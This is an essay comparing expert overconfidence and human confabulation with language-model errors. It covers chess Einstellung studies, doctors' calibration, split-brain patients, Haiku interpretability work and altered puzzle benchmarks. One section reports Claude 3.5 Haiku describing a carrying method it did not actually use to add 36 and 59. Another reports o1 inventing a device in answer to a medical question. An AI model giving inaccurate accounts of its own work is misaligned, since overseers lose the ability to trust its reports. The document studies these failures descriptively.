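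### When the familiar answer hides a better one

When an unfamiliar problem looks familiar, people may fixate on a solution they know even though the problem calls for another. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. With jugs that hold 23, 49 and 3 litres, for example, you can measure 20 litres by filling the largest jug, then pouring off 23 litres once and 3 litres twice, or by filling the 23-litre jug and pouring off 3 litres once. Luchins first gave people five puzzles that the long method solved, and over 80% of these people then missed the short method on puzzles that allowed both. On a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done the practice puzzles.

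Luchins's subjects had practised for only a few minutes. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested whether years of practice make the effect worse. They showed strong chess players a position with two ways to win and asked them to find the shortest. One was the smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence in which the attacker gives up the queen to make an enemy piece block the king's escape. The other took three moves but was less well known. Players who missed the shorter win then saw a second version, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only the second version.

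| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the three-move win, smothered mate available | Found it, smothered mate unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

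The experts who missed the three-move win all found it once the smothered mate was removed. While the mate was available, masters did about as well as Class B players did without it, and candidate masters did no better than average players. Bilalić and colleagues estimated the drop at about three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the weaker player would normally have no chance in a game.

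More expertise made players less rigid, contrary to the common idea that experts become inflexible. All six grandmasters found the shorter win, but with so few of them, that result probably overstates grandmasters' ability. The curve the researchers fitted to all the results gives an average grandmaster a 64% chance of finding it.

A second experiment gave 36 other players more ordinary positions and told them to find the best move. On the four harder problems, the strongest group (international masters and grandmasters) found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Every expert solved a fifth, easier problem, where the familiar move trapped only weaker players. The familiar move was second best in most of these positions, although in one it led to a forced loss, and fewer than one in five candidate masters found the best move there. But in a later eye-tracking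 experiment, all of the experts avoided a familiar move that was a blunder.

The third experiment most closely resembles a specialist meeting an unusual case. Twelve players who specialised in one opening first solved a position where a standard plan works. They then solved another where a bishop stands on a different square and the plan fails. In the third position, the bishop was still on that square, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, but all seven other players missed it. These seven had learned both a rule and its usual exception, and the exception misled them. Most of them mentioned the right plan and rejected it.

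### Searching without finding

In the first experiment, every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically 7 to 10 seconds, before giving the smothered mate as their answer. They had no reason to doubt it, since it did win the game.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, tracked the eyes of expert chess players and found that they kept looking at information that fit their first idea, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. An expert who sincerely reports having checked for other explanations may therefore have checked very little. People are supposed to do best at warning others when they might be wrong, but in this case the expert gives no warning.

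Other experts underestimated how often players miss the shorter win. Bilalić and colleagues showed both winning lines to 12 strong players and asked how many of their peers would find the shorter one. The players guessed 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, but the true figures were 18% and 0%. One player told the researchers that they would "have to find a harder problem than this". People who know an answer find it hard to imagine missing it, so we should be careful about claiming that no person would make a model's mistake.

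The way a problem looks can also mislead experts in fields other than chess. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study by Lewandowsky and Kirsner in which expert bush-fire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context in which the researchers presented the problem. Only the most senior expert resolved the contradiction. Bilalić and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge. The experts still beat the novices, but had more trouble than the novices with deep changes to the rules.

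Bilalić and colleagues object that bridge with new rules is a new game, at which nobody is an expert. This is a good objection to using the bridge results as evidence that expertise makes people inflexible, but a new game is the right test of how experts handle unfamiliar problems. The bridge players lost only part of their advantage, which is about as close as these studies come to graceful degradation. In the Einstellung experiments, by contrast, experts did much worse and showed no sign of doubt, because the problem still looked like one they knew. Researchers have since tested language models on similarly misleading problems.

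### Doctors and difficult cases

A doctor's doubt helps a patient only if it appears in the right cases. Meyer and colleagues tested whether it does in a 2013 study, described in *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the medical malpractice insurer CRICO. They gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received the information in stages, from the patient's history to the decisive test. At each stage before that test, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

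The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Their accuracy dropped steeply, roughly as adviser A's did on rare questions in the earlier example, while their confidence stayed nearly as flat as adviser B's.

The researchers also asked what further help the doctors would want. On harder cases, the doctors asked for more reference materials but generally not for more tests or consultations, so they could not be relied on to hand off the cases they couldn't handle. More confident doctors asked for fewer tests.

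Aiyer, Higham and Yeung's *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* reviewed 77 studies of confidence in diagnosis, 33 of which analysed calibration. It found little evidence of good calibration at any level of experience. Some studies found overconfidence, especially on complex cases, while others found underconfidence, which was more typical of trainees. But in some studies, more experienced clinicians were better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence. In another, they were no more accurate at first but were more willing to change their diagnosis.

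Several findings in the review suggest that confidence and accuracy have partly different causes. Clinicians became more confident when they received extra information, even when it had no diagnostic value. A misleading patient history led both novices and experienced clinicians to the wrong diagnosis, while their confidence stayed fairly high. The second finding resembles the Einstellung effect, in that an early explanation fits well enough that clinicians stop looking for others.

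Most of this evidence comes from written cases, because researchers need to know the right answer, and with real patients they often don't. Written cases may not reflect how people behave at work. One study in the review found that nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Doctors also routinely abstain from a diagnosis by asking the patient to come back in a week, which a questionnaire that requires a diagnosis cannot record. And because researchers chose the two hard cases, the results don't show how often doctors see cases that hard.

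### The hard-easy effect

In what psychologists call the hard-easy effect, people are overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. One explanation is that people underestimate how hard the hard questions are, but the pattern can also appear in someone whose confidence is perfectly calibrated, if their judgments of difficulty contain random error.

Suppose a doctor sees 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones, and correctly diagnoses 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. The doctor isn't told which cases are hard, but their sense of whether a case is easy or hard is right 75% of the time.

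Of the cases that feel easy, three quarters are easy and one quarter are hard, so the doctor is right on 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of them. Of those that feel hard, the doctor is right on 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%. Suppose the doctor has learned these rates from experience and states 80% confidence in the first group and 60% in the second. The doctor is then perfectly calibrated. A researcher who knows the labels sorts the same cases differently:

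| Cases | Right | Average stated confidence | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 90% | 75% | 15 points too low |
| 50 hard | 50% | 65% | 15 points too high |
| All 100 | 70% | 70% | none |

The doctor's confidence on hard cases averages 65% because a quarter of them feel easy and get 80% confidence, while the rest get 60%. The researcher would report overconfidence on hard cases, although the doctor has no general tendency to be too sure. As the doctor's feeling of difficulty gets noisier, both averages move closer to 70% and the apparent errors grow.

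The right remedy depends on the explanation. If doctors were always 15 points too confident, we could teach them to subtract 15 points. If the doctor in the example did this, the doctor's confidence would be right on hard cases but 30 points too low on easy ones, which would lead to many unnecessary tests. This doctor needs a better way to tell hard cases from easy ones.

Noise of this kind can't explain all of the doctors' results in the 2013 study. If we treat their ratings as percentages, which is a rough reading, they were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. Both errors are in the same direction, so they don't cancel out as the errors in the example do.

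The choice of cases may explain part of the remainder. If internists diagnose about 70% of their everyday patients correctly, an average confidence of 68% would be about right for their usual work but far too high for cases that researchers had picked to be difficult. Still, the doctors were barely less confident on the harder cases. For a patient with one of those cases, it makes little difference whether the doctor is overconfident in general or just can't tell that the case is hard.

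### Forecasters and feedback

Weather forecasters have a much better reputation for judging how certain they should be. The US National Weather Service has attached probabilities to its public rain forecasts since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters can give reliable (roughly, calibrated) probabilities for rain and temperature.

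Weather forecasters' skill may be narrower than it sounds. For an earlier report, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (1973), Murphy and Winkler asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for several probabilities at once. One was the average chance of rain at a single point in the area, which is what forecasters officially give the public. The forecasters also gave the chance at each of five rain gauges, and the mean of those five matched their average for the area exactly in 86% of cases.

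The forecasters also estimated a less familiar quantity, the chance of rain anywhere in the area. This can't be lower than the chance at any one gauge, because rain at the gauge is rain in the area, and it can be much higher. If two towns each have a 30% chance of rain and their showers are independent, the chance that at least one gets rain is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. Yet in about 8% of cases the forecasters gave a figure for the area below their highest figure for a single gauge, which is impossible, and in 89% they gave exactly the same figure. Equal figures may be nearly right for widespread winter rain, and the experiment did run through a winter, but Murphy and Winkler still concluded that the forecasters probably misunderstood the area probability. Their early analysis compared the forecasts only with each other, not with the rain that fell, so it tests consistency and not calibration.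 But it shows practised forecasters making elementary mistakes when the question changes slightly.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The expert's environment must be regular enough that some signs predict what will happen, and the expert must have had plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback. Forecasting tomorrow's rain meets both conditions, because weather follows physical laws and the forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained. If someone keeps a record, a forecaster who states a probability every day also gets feedback on those probabilities.

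Diagnosis often meets the first condition but not the second. Aiyer and colleagues note that doctors who hear nothing more about a patient may act as if their diagnosis was right. The patient may have recovered without treatment or gone to another hospital. Calibration improved when researchers provided feedback during training, as we would expect from the two conditions.

Experts learn less from feedback in politics than in weather forecasting, because wars and elections are less regular than rainfall and a prediction may take years to fail. Even then, the expert can dispute what the failure means. Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that when events contradicted their predictions, expert political scientists discounted the evidence and kept their theories.

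Chess seems to meet both conditions perfectly, yet the Einstellung effect is common among chess players. A player who wins by smothered mate gets prompt, accurate feedback that the move worked, but isn't told that a quicker win was available. Similarly, a doctor whose treatment cures the patient may never learn that a safer one would also have worked. The conditions help explain how experts learn what usually works, but that knowledge can keep them from seeing a better option.

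They also suggest why even good experts should be less reliable on rare cases, where they have had little practice with feedback. A forecaster's excellent record comes mostly from ordinary days, so a few badly judged freak storms would barely change it. To learn whether forecasters know when a case is beyond their expertise, we would need separate records of their forecasts for unusual weather.

### How much of the caution belongs to the expert

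At work, experts rarely face the full range of problems a researcher could give them. Dentists are not licensed to perform heart surgery, however confident they feel. Receptionists and referral rules send many unusual patients elsewhere before a general practitioner has to decide anything. A profession's public record therefore reflects both its members' judgement and the rules about who sees which case.

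A made-up example shows how much a referral rule can reduce errors. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 900 with routine conditions and 100 with rare ones. Its doctors correctly diagnose 95% of the routine cases and 30% of the rare ones, so they make 45 + 70 = 115 errors. The clinic then adopts a rule that sends anyone with certain symptoms to a specialist. The rule picks out 80 of the 100 rare cases, and the specialists diagnose 80% of those correctly. The total falls to 75 errors: 45 on routine cases, 14 on the rare cases the rule missed and 16 by the specialists. The clinic now appears much better at recognising its limits, even though its doctors are as overconfident as before.

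Some safeguards, like this rule, work even when the expert has no doubts, but others, such as asking a colleague, usually depend on someone feeling unsure. The 2013 study suggests that safeguards that depend on doubt will often fail on hard cases, because doctors don't feel unsure enough to use them. However, one study in Aiyer and colleagues' review linked higher confidence to more referrals, when we might have expected fewer. Perhaps some doctors refer patients because they are sure which specialist is needed.

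The studies don't show exactly how much of the caution comes from individual experts and how much from their institutions, because almost all of them tested people alone. Of the 77 in the review, only one examined confidence in group decisions, and it found that a panel from several disciplines was more confident and better calibrated than a single clinician. That supports the idea that institutions supply part of the caution, but it is one study. A better test would give doctors the same cases twice, once alone and once with their usual colleagues and referral rules, and count the errors that reach the patient.

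The value of a second opinion also depends on who gives it. All 11 candidate masters in the first chess experiment missed the three-move win, so a second candidate master would have agreed with the first and not helped, while any of the six grandmasters would have found it. In hospitals, the second doctor often receives the first doctor's diagnosis when taking on the patient. Aiyer and colleagues report that clinicians find early suggestions hard to ignore and consider fewer alternatives after hearing one. Explicitly asking clinicians to consider other diagnoses improved their accuracy and calibration in one study, whereas simply telling them to reflect did not help. Hospitals might get more independent second opinions if the second doctor examined the patient before reading the first diagnosis.

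## Confabulation in patients, in healthy people and in models

The chess experts who thought they were looking for other moves were sincere but wrong about their own thinking. Some people with brain damage are just as sincerely wrong about where they live, whom they married or what year it is. Clinicians call this confabulation, and some doctors and researchers think the word also suits language models that invent facts. If they are right, people can confidently invent facts too, and how models compare with experts depends on which people do so and how often.

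### False memories in Korsakoff's syndrome

Zhou, Fox and colleagues (2015) describe confabulation as false memories that people with amnesia produce without meaning to (*Artery of Percheron Infarction as an Unusual Cause of Korsakoff's Syndrome*). Some confabulations are unprompted, while others fill a gap in memory when the person is asked a question, often with real events moved to the wrong time. Healthy people can also produce the second type, according to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*.

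Korsakoff's syndrome results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking, and damages memory far more than other mental abilities. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day. A neighbour found him collapsed on the pavement one August in the early 2000s. In hospital, C said that it was December 1976 and that he was 42. He said he had not seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, although his brother was visiting him every week. He also said that he had recently married a local girl and had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, both of which had been true decades earlier.

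C's IQ was 90, not far below the 101 that Kopelman estimated for him before the illness, but his delayed recall of a short story was in the lowest 1% of the population. Kopelman also gave him a test of confabulation and compared his scores with the average of two people of similar age without the illness. Higher scores mean more confabulation:

| Type of question | Patient C | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
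| Facts about his or her own life | 7 | 0 |
| Events in his or her own life | 11 | 0 |
| Time and place | 9 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 5 |
| Own life, where people should say "I don't know" | 5 | 2 |
| General knowledge, where people should say "I don't know" | 1 | 2 |

C's extra errors were almost all about himself and his surroundings. He did no worse on general knowledge than the other two, who also invented a few answers to questions they should have declined, such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did for a living. Two people are too few to estimate how often healthy people do this. But C's pattern of errors is nearly the opposite of a language model's, since a model has no childhood or marriage to misremember and makes its mistakes about the outside world.

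A stranger could easily have believed C. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that most confabulations are plausible, because patients build them from habits and often-repeated events. Another patient, MG, told the radiologist while waiting for a brain scan that he had only come to the hospital with a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The radiologist suspected nothing, although the friend did not exist.

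Asking a patient to explain a confabulation may not help, because the patient may invent a second one to support the first. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who had been married for 30 years. He correctly said that he had four children, but he also said that he had been married for four months. Asked how both could be true, he falsely said that the children were adopted. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes A.R., a 77-year-old woman who talked about journeys she had never made and gave plausible reasons for having no photographs of them. Her other test results were mostly normal.

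### Explaining an action without knowing its cause

People with intact memories can also confabulate about why they did something. The clearest evidence comes from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side. If researchers flash a message on the left of a screen after the operation, it doesn't reach the hemisphere that controls speech.

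One such patient, PS, was unusual because his right hemisphere could read. In an experiment recounted in *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020), researchers flashed the words "stand up" to that hemisphere, and PS stood up. When the experimenter asked why, he replied, "Oh, I needed to stretch." LeDoux and colleagues call this pure confabulation because the hemisphere that produced his answer had no access to the instruction.

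The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who ran many of these studies, describes another in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). He and LeDoux showed a chicken's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to the right. When choosing matching pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snowy scene, which the left hemisphere, the one that speaks, had not seen. Asked about the choices, the patient said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that his answer began "Oh, that's simple." An honest answer would have been that he didn't know why his left hand had chosen the shovel.

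Gazzaniga attributes these stories to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that constantly looks for reasons, in healthy people as well as in patients. The patients show that a person can give a fluent reason without knowing the real one, but not how often healthy people do so, since their speaking hemisphere normally receives the missing information. Gazzaniga also warns against generalising from a few patients. His first three cases suggested that the right hemisphere understood a good deal of language, but most people's right hemispheres turned out to understand almost none.

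### Healthy people who see patterns in chance

Scientific American also reports an experiment by George Wolford that shows something similar in healthy people. Participants guess whether a light will appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order, so anyone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. Participants soon notice that the top is more common, but they try to work out the whole sequence, firmly believe that they can, and are right only 68% of the time.

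We would expect that figure if they guessed "top" 80% of the time with no idea when the light would be there (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Their theories about the sequence therefore didn't help them predict it. Rats tend to choose the top every time and do better. The right hemisphere of split-brain patients does the same, while the left hemisphere looks for a pattern and can always supply a theory when asked.

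Healthy people also remember things that never happened. Gazzaniga describes tests in which people recalled much of what researchers had shown them but usually also claimed to remember items they had not been shown. In split-brain patients, the left hemisphere made many of these false reports, while the right gave a more accurate account. He suggests that people form a general idea of what happened and then add events consistent with it. His article is for general readers and gives no rates for these false memories.

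The findings about the reasons people give are probably more relevant to experts than C's false marriage, because a doctor who can't remember the year will soon stop seeing patients. A healthy doctor who explains a diagnosis may, like Wolford's subjects, sincerely offer a theory that had little to do with getting it right. A colleague should therefore check the diagnosis against the evidence, even if the explanation is good.

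### Why a familiar name can produce an invented fact

Researchers can look inside a language model in ways they can't look inside a patient. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024 by their employer, Anthropic. A model's units are hard to interpret because each one is involved in many unrelated tasks, so they built a substitute model from about 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable idea. They traced which features influenced which as the model answered a question. Then they strengthened or weakened the same features in the real model to see whether its answer changed as they expected from the trace.

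Lindsey and colleagues tested Haiku on Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When it simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". As a chatbot, it replied that it could not find a record of a sports figure with that name. The trace suggests how chatbot training stopped the guess. Any question to the chatbot activates a group of "can't answer" features, so it declines by default. An unfamiliar name makes these features more active, while a familiar one, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features that suppress them, and the model answers "Basketball".

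To test this account, the researchers activated the "known" features during the question about Batkin. Haiku then named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes began its reply with a word such as "Hypothetical", which suggests uncertainty.

The same mechanism can fail without interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it responded that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" features, even though the model apparently could not identify his papers. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features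 strongly enough, Haiku also declined to answer about Karpathy.

In this case, the model's signal for "I know this" responded to the person, not the fact in question. Kalai and colleagues' theory explains why a model lacks rare facts but can still produce a plausible guess. Haiku's mechanism offers one reason why training a model to decline doesn't always stop it from guessing. If this mechanism is typical, a model should be especially likely to confabulate obscure facts about famous people, and less likely to confabulate about people it has never come across. Its accuracy would not simply fall as questions became less familiar. The chess experts also went wrong because a position looked like one they knew.

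*Do I Know This Entity?*, a paper from a 2025 machine-learning conference, found similar signals for athletes and films. Adjusting these signals could make a chatbot refuse questions about familiar names or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The researchers had found the signals with tools trained on the base model, which had not yet been through chatbot training. This suggests that the base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that chatbot training teaches it to use that distinction to either answer or refuse.

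The account of Haiku is still incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes. To get interesting effects, they had to change the features far more than an ordinary question does. In one test, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, so other parts of the model must also be involved. The work shows that one small model from 2024 can invent facts in this way, but it doesn't show how many of that model's errors have this cause, or whether larger and newer models share the mechanism.

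### A false account of a correct sum

Lindsey and colleagues also found a close parallel to the split-brain patients. They asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Two processes had run side by side inside the model. One estimated the total at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together, these results gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

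They then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right total, but the trace showed no sign of it. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to do them separately, through adjustments to its internal connections that no text describes.

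Like PS, Haiku gave the reason that an observer would expect. PS had received the instruction, although the hemisphere that spoke didn't have access to it, whereas there is no evidence that any part of Haiku contained a correct description of its own method. Anyone could still follow the steps in Haiku's explanation to confirm that 95 was right. But the explanation would mislead someone who wanted to know which sums the model was likely to get wrong, because forgetting to carry produces different mistakes from estimating badly.

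This example is a single sum, and the model gave its explanation after the answer. A model that writes out its working before it answers may depend on what it has written, as DeepSeek-R1 apparently did when it spelled out a word to count the letters. So the example doesn't show that all the reasoning a model writes down is invented.

### A damaged model and patients with aphasia

If models resemble patients, the two might fail on the same items. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) tested this with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. The 88 patients had tried to name 175 pictures, most of them many times. The researchers damaged LLaVA 1.6, an open model that accepts images, by adding random noise to its internal connections, then gave it the same pictures. They varied the amount and location of the damage and collected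 about 37 million answers.

They sorted the answers into eight categories, one of which was the correct name, and checked whether the patients and the damaged model produced each category on the same pictures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pictures ranked identically for both, and 0 would mean no relation. For correct answers it was 0.50, so pictures that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other. Five types of error, including naming a related thing, such as "dog" for a cat, had correlations from 0.32 to 0.44.

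Two types of error did not match: saying a real word that sounds similar, such as "mat" for "cat", and producing an invented word unrelated to the right one. Their correlations were 0.11 and 0.08, too close to zero to tell apart from chance. Yang and colleagues had predicted this, because a person has to assemble the sounds of a word before saying it, while the model picks pieces of text and never handles sounds. The contrast with the matching types is a little less clear than it looks, because the uncertainty range for "mat" errors (−0.04 to 0.26) overlaps with the range for "dog" errors (0.17 to 0.46).

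The matches are also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they may seem. Both the patients and the model had trouble with stethoscopes and microscopes, possibly because these are less common objects with long names. Excluding failures to answer, the patients' most frequent type of error on a picture never matched the model's. As in the digit-span test, the patients and the model overlapped moderately in which items they got wrong but little in the kinds of errors they made.

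Before the researchers damaged LLaVA, its pattern of success barely correlated with the patients' (0.13). An ordinary chatbot has not had its connections scrambled, so these results don't support the idea that everyday chatbot errors resemble the effects of brain damage. Aphasia also differs from confabulation. A patient with aphasia who says "dog" for a cat has trouble finding the word, but may know what is in the picture.

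### How far the likeness goes

The comparison with confabulation is strongest for the type of error. Haiku and the patients both filled a gap with something plausible, often something real but misplaced. C's marriage had happened, but not recently, and the ImageNet paper exists, but other people wrote it. Both kinds of answer fit the context well enough to be accepted, as the radiologist accepted MG's. Neither the patients nor Haiku showed any sign of trying to deceive. C believed what he said. Haiku named a paper because the signal to decline was too weak, an explanation that doesn't require it to believe or intend anything.

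Models resemble patients less closely in memory. C had lived through the events he misdated, but he could not form new memories, so he did not remember his brother's weekly visits. A model may never have learned which papers Karpathy wrote, but it can usually answer from the list if a user pastes it in.

Self-monitoring also differs between patients and models. Kopelman attributes C's persistent confabulation to shrinkage of the frontal lobes, and an instruction would not have restored C's doubts. Haiku's tendency to decline to answer came from training, and developers can strengthen or weaken such a tendency. Users can change it too. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining when it was told to guess.

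The largest difference between patients and models is who confabulates and for how long. Only a minority of people who misuse alcohol develop Korsakoff's syndrome. Kopelman reports that unprompted confabulation usually fades between nine months and three years after it starts, and sometimes sooner, though half the patients in one of his studies still confabulated briefly when questioned. Hospitals and families generally know who these patients are and don't ask them for professional advice. A language model that invents a paper for one person also answers everybody else's questions, and it may answer most of them correctly.

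### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

Several people have objected to calling these errors "hallucinations". On a 2023 page titled *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors*, a faculty member at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, points out that a hallucination is a sensory experience of something that isn't there. A chatbot that invents a reference has not seen or heard anything. The faculty member prefers "confabulation", which involves false memories without an intent to deceive or any awareness that they are false. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, a report on the medical-imaging news site AuntMinnie, quotes a letter to JAMA Internal Medicine in which the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton calls "confabulation" more appropriate and consistent with clinical usage.

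The newer word, "confabulation", has a practical advantage over "hallucination", which suggests something bizarre. A reader watching for the bizarre may accept an invented court case or article title that looks ordinary. But in the strict clinical sense, confabulation requires amnesia, which would rule out the split-brain patients as well as the models. The word also implies that the speaker believes the false account, and nobody has established that models have beliefs.

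The term "confabulation" also doesn't cover everything people call hallucination. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK even though the word was in the question, so it wasn't filling a gap in its knowledge of the world. A model that repeats a popular myth from its training text hasn't invented anything. The term fits Haiku's answer about Karpathy much better than it fits these two errors, which call for different remedies.

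## Experiments that alter a familiar problem

Researchers can rarely tell from a wrong answer alone why a model gave it. They can learn more by changing a detail of a problem the model usually solves and checking whether the model still solves it. Bilalić and colleagues did this with chess experts by moving one bishop so that the smothered mate, a familiar checkmate pattern, no longer worked.

Some experiments change how a problem looks but keep the method of solving it, for example by replacing the digits in a puzzle with symbols. Anyone who understands the method should do about as well as before. Other experiments keep the familiar look but change the correct answer, so anyone who relies on the familiar look will wrongly give the old answer.

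If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on the altered problems, the alteration may have made them harder or confusing. If people's accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%, the model has a weakness that people don't share. If people also fall to 60%, the new problems are probably just harder. A complete experiment therefore tests both people and models on both the original and the altered problems. *Response* (2023), an early test of altered letter puzzles, used people's scores this way to confirm that the new problems were valid.

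### Letters in the wrong order

If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. In an earlier study, Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it could reason by analogy. But the alphabet appears in its usual order all over the internet, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences.

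*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) uses letter puzzles in invented alphabets. In one alphabet, b and u trade places, so it begins a, u, c, d and later runs s, t, b, v. The solver sees this alphabet and an example in which a u c d becomes a u c e. The rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, so i j k l still becomes i j k m. But q r s t becomes q r s b, because b now follows t. A solver who slips back into the ordinary alphabet will write q r s u.

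Other alphabets had up to 20 letters out of place or consisted of symbols. Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 people online and gave each of them 14 puzzles. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well in every alphabet, averaging 75%. The models did much worse when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, GPT-3 got 49% of these puzzles right, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%.

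People's advantage was less clear on harder puzzles, which added complications such as reversing the letters or putting an irrelevant letter between them. With three complications, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 20%, and shuffling the alphabet made little difference to either. People also did much worse on symbol puzzles once there was even one complication, so they coped well with a strange alphabet only when the puzzle was otherwise easy.

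Lewis and Mitchell found a sharper contrast with grids of digits. Each grid has three rows and three columns that follow a pattern, and the solver fills in a blank, normally at the bottom right. The researchers either moved the blank or replaced the digits with symbols:

| Version of the puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digits replaced with symbols | 70.4% | 79.2% |
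| Blank moved | 77.1% | 47.7% |

GPT-4 did better than people on the original puzzles, but its score fell 33 points when the blank moved, while people's scores rose slightly. In a separate check on a simple grid, GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions, so it could apparently read the layout. The drop probably comes from its training. When the blank comes last, the answer is the next piece of text, which is what a language model is trained to predict. When the blank is in the middle, the model has to use digits that come after it.

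*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that language models may understand the analogies in the letter puzzles but fail because shuffled alphabets require counting, which they do badly. When GPT-4 could write and run a short program to find each letter's position, it solved such puzzles about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell had already checked that their models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet, so counting may not explain every error on the simplest puzzles. Still, the reply shows that one weak step can cause a large drop in accuracy, and that a simple tool can sometimes fix it. Lewis and Mitchell also asked for an immediate answer and did not test models trained to reason step by step, so their scores describe an earlier generation of models.

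### Medical questions built as traps

In *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025), Kim, Podlasek and colleagues tried to trigger the Einstellung effect in models. That February they released M-ARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The questions resemble common exam cases but contain a detail that makes the usual response wrong. They included a question only if at least two of three physicians agreed that a new medical graduate could reasonably be expected to answer it.

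In one test question, a patient who has lived his whole life on a space station, where his blood pressure is normally about 90/60, arrives in the emergency department apparently asleep. His pulse is 40 and his blood pressure is 75/59. The options are to shock his heart, give epinephrine, give norepinephrine, secure his airway or try to wake him. The correct answer is to try to wake him, but GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure. It rejected waking him because this "might not directly address the underlying issue of low blood pressure".

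Another question concerns a boy who was born without a left arm and has recently lost his right arm below the elbow. OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring his blood pressure again on his forehead with "specialized pediatric cuffs," which do not exist. Rechecking a doubtful reading is usually sensible, but the model made up a device to do it.

Five physicians averaged 66% on the 100 questions. The best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 50% and 48%, and several others did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues also asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days each time, and measured a model's confidence by how often its answers agreed. The models were overconfident by this measure. They often repeated the same wrong answer, so a doctor who asked again would often not have discovered the error.

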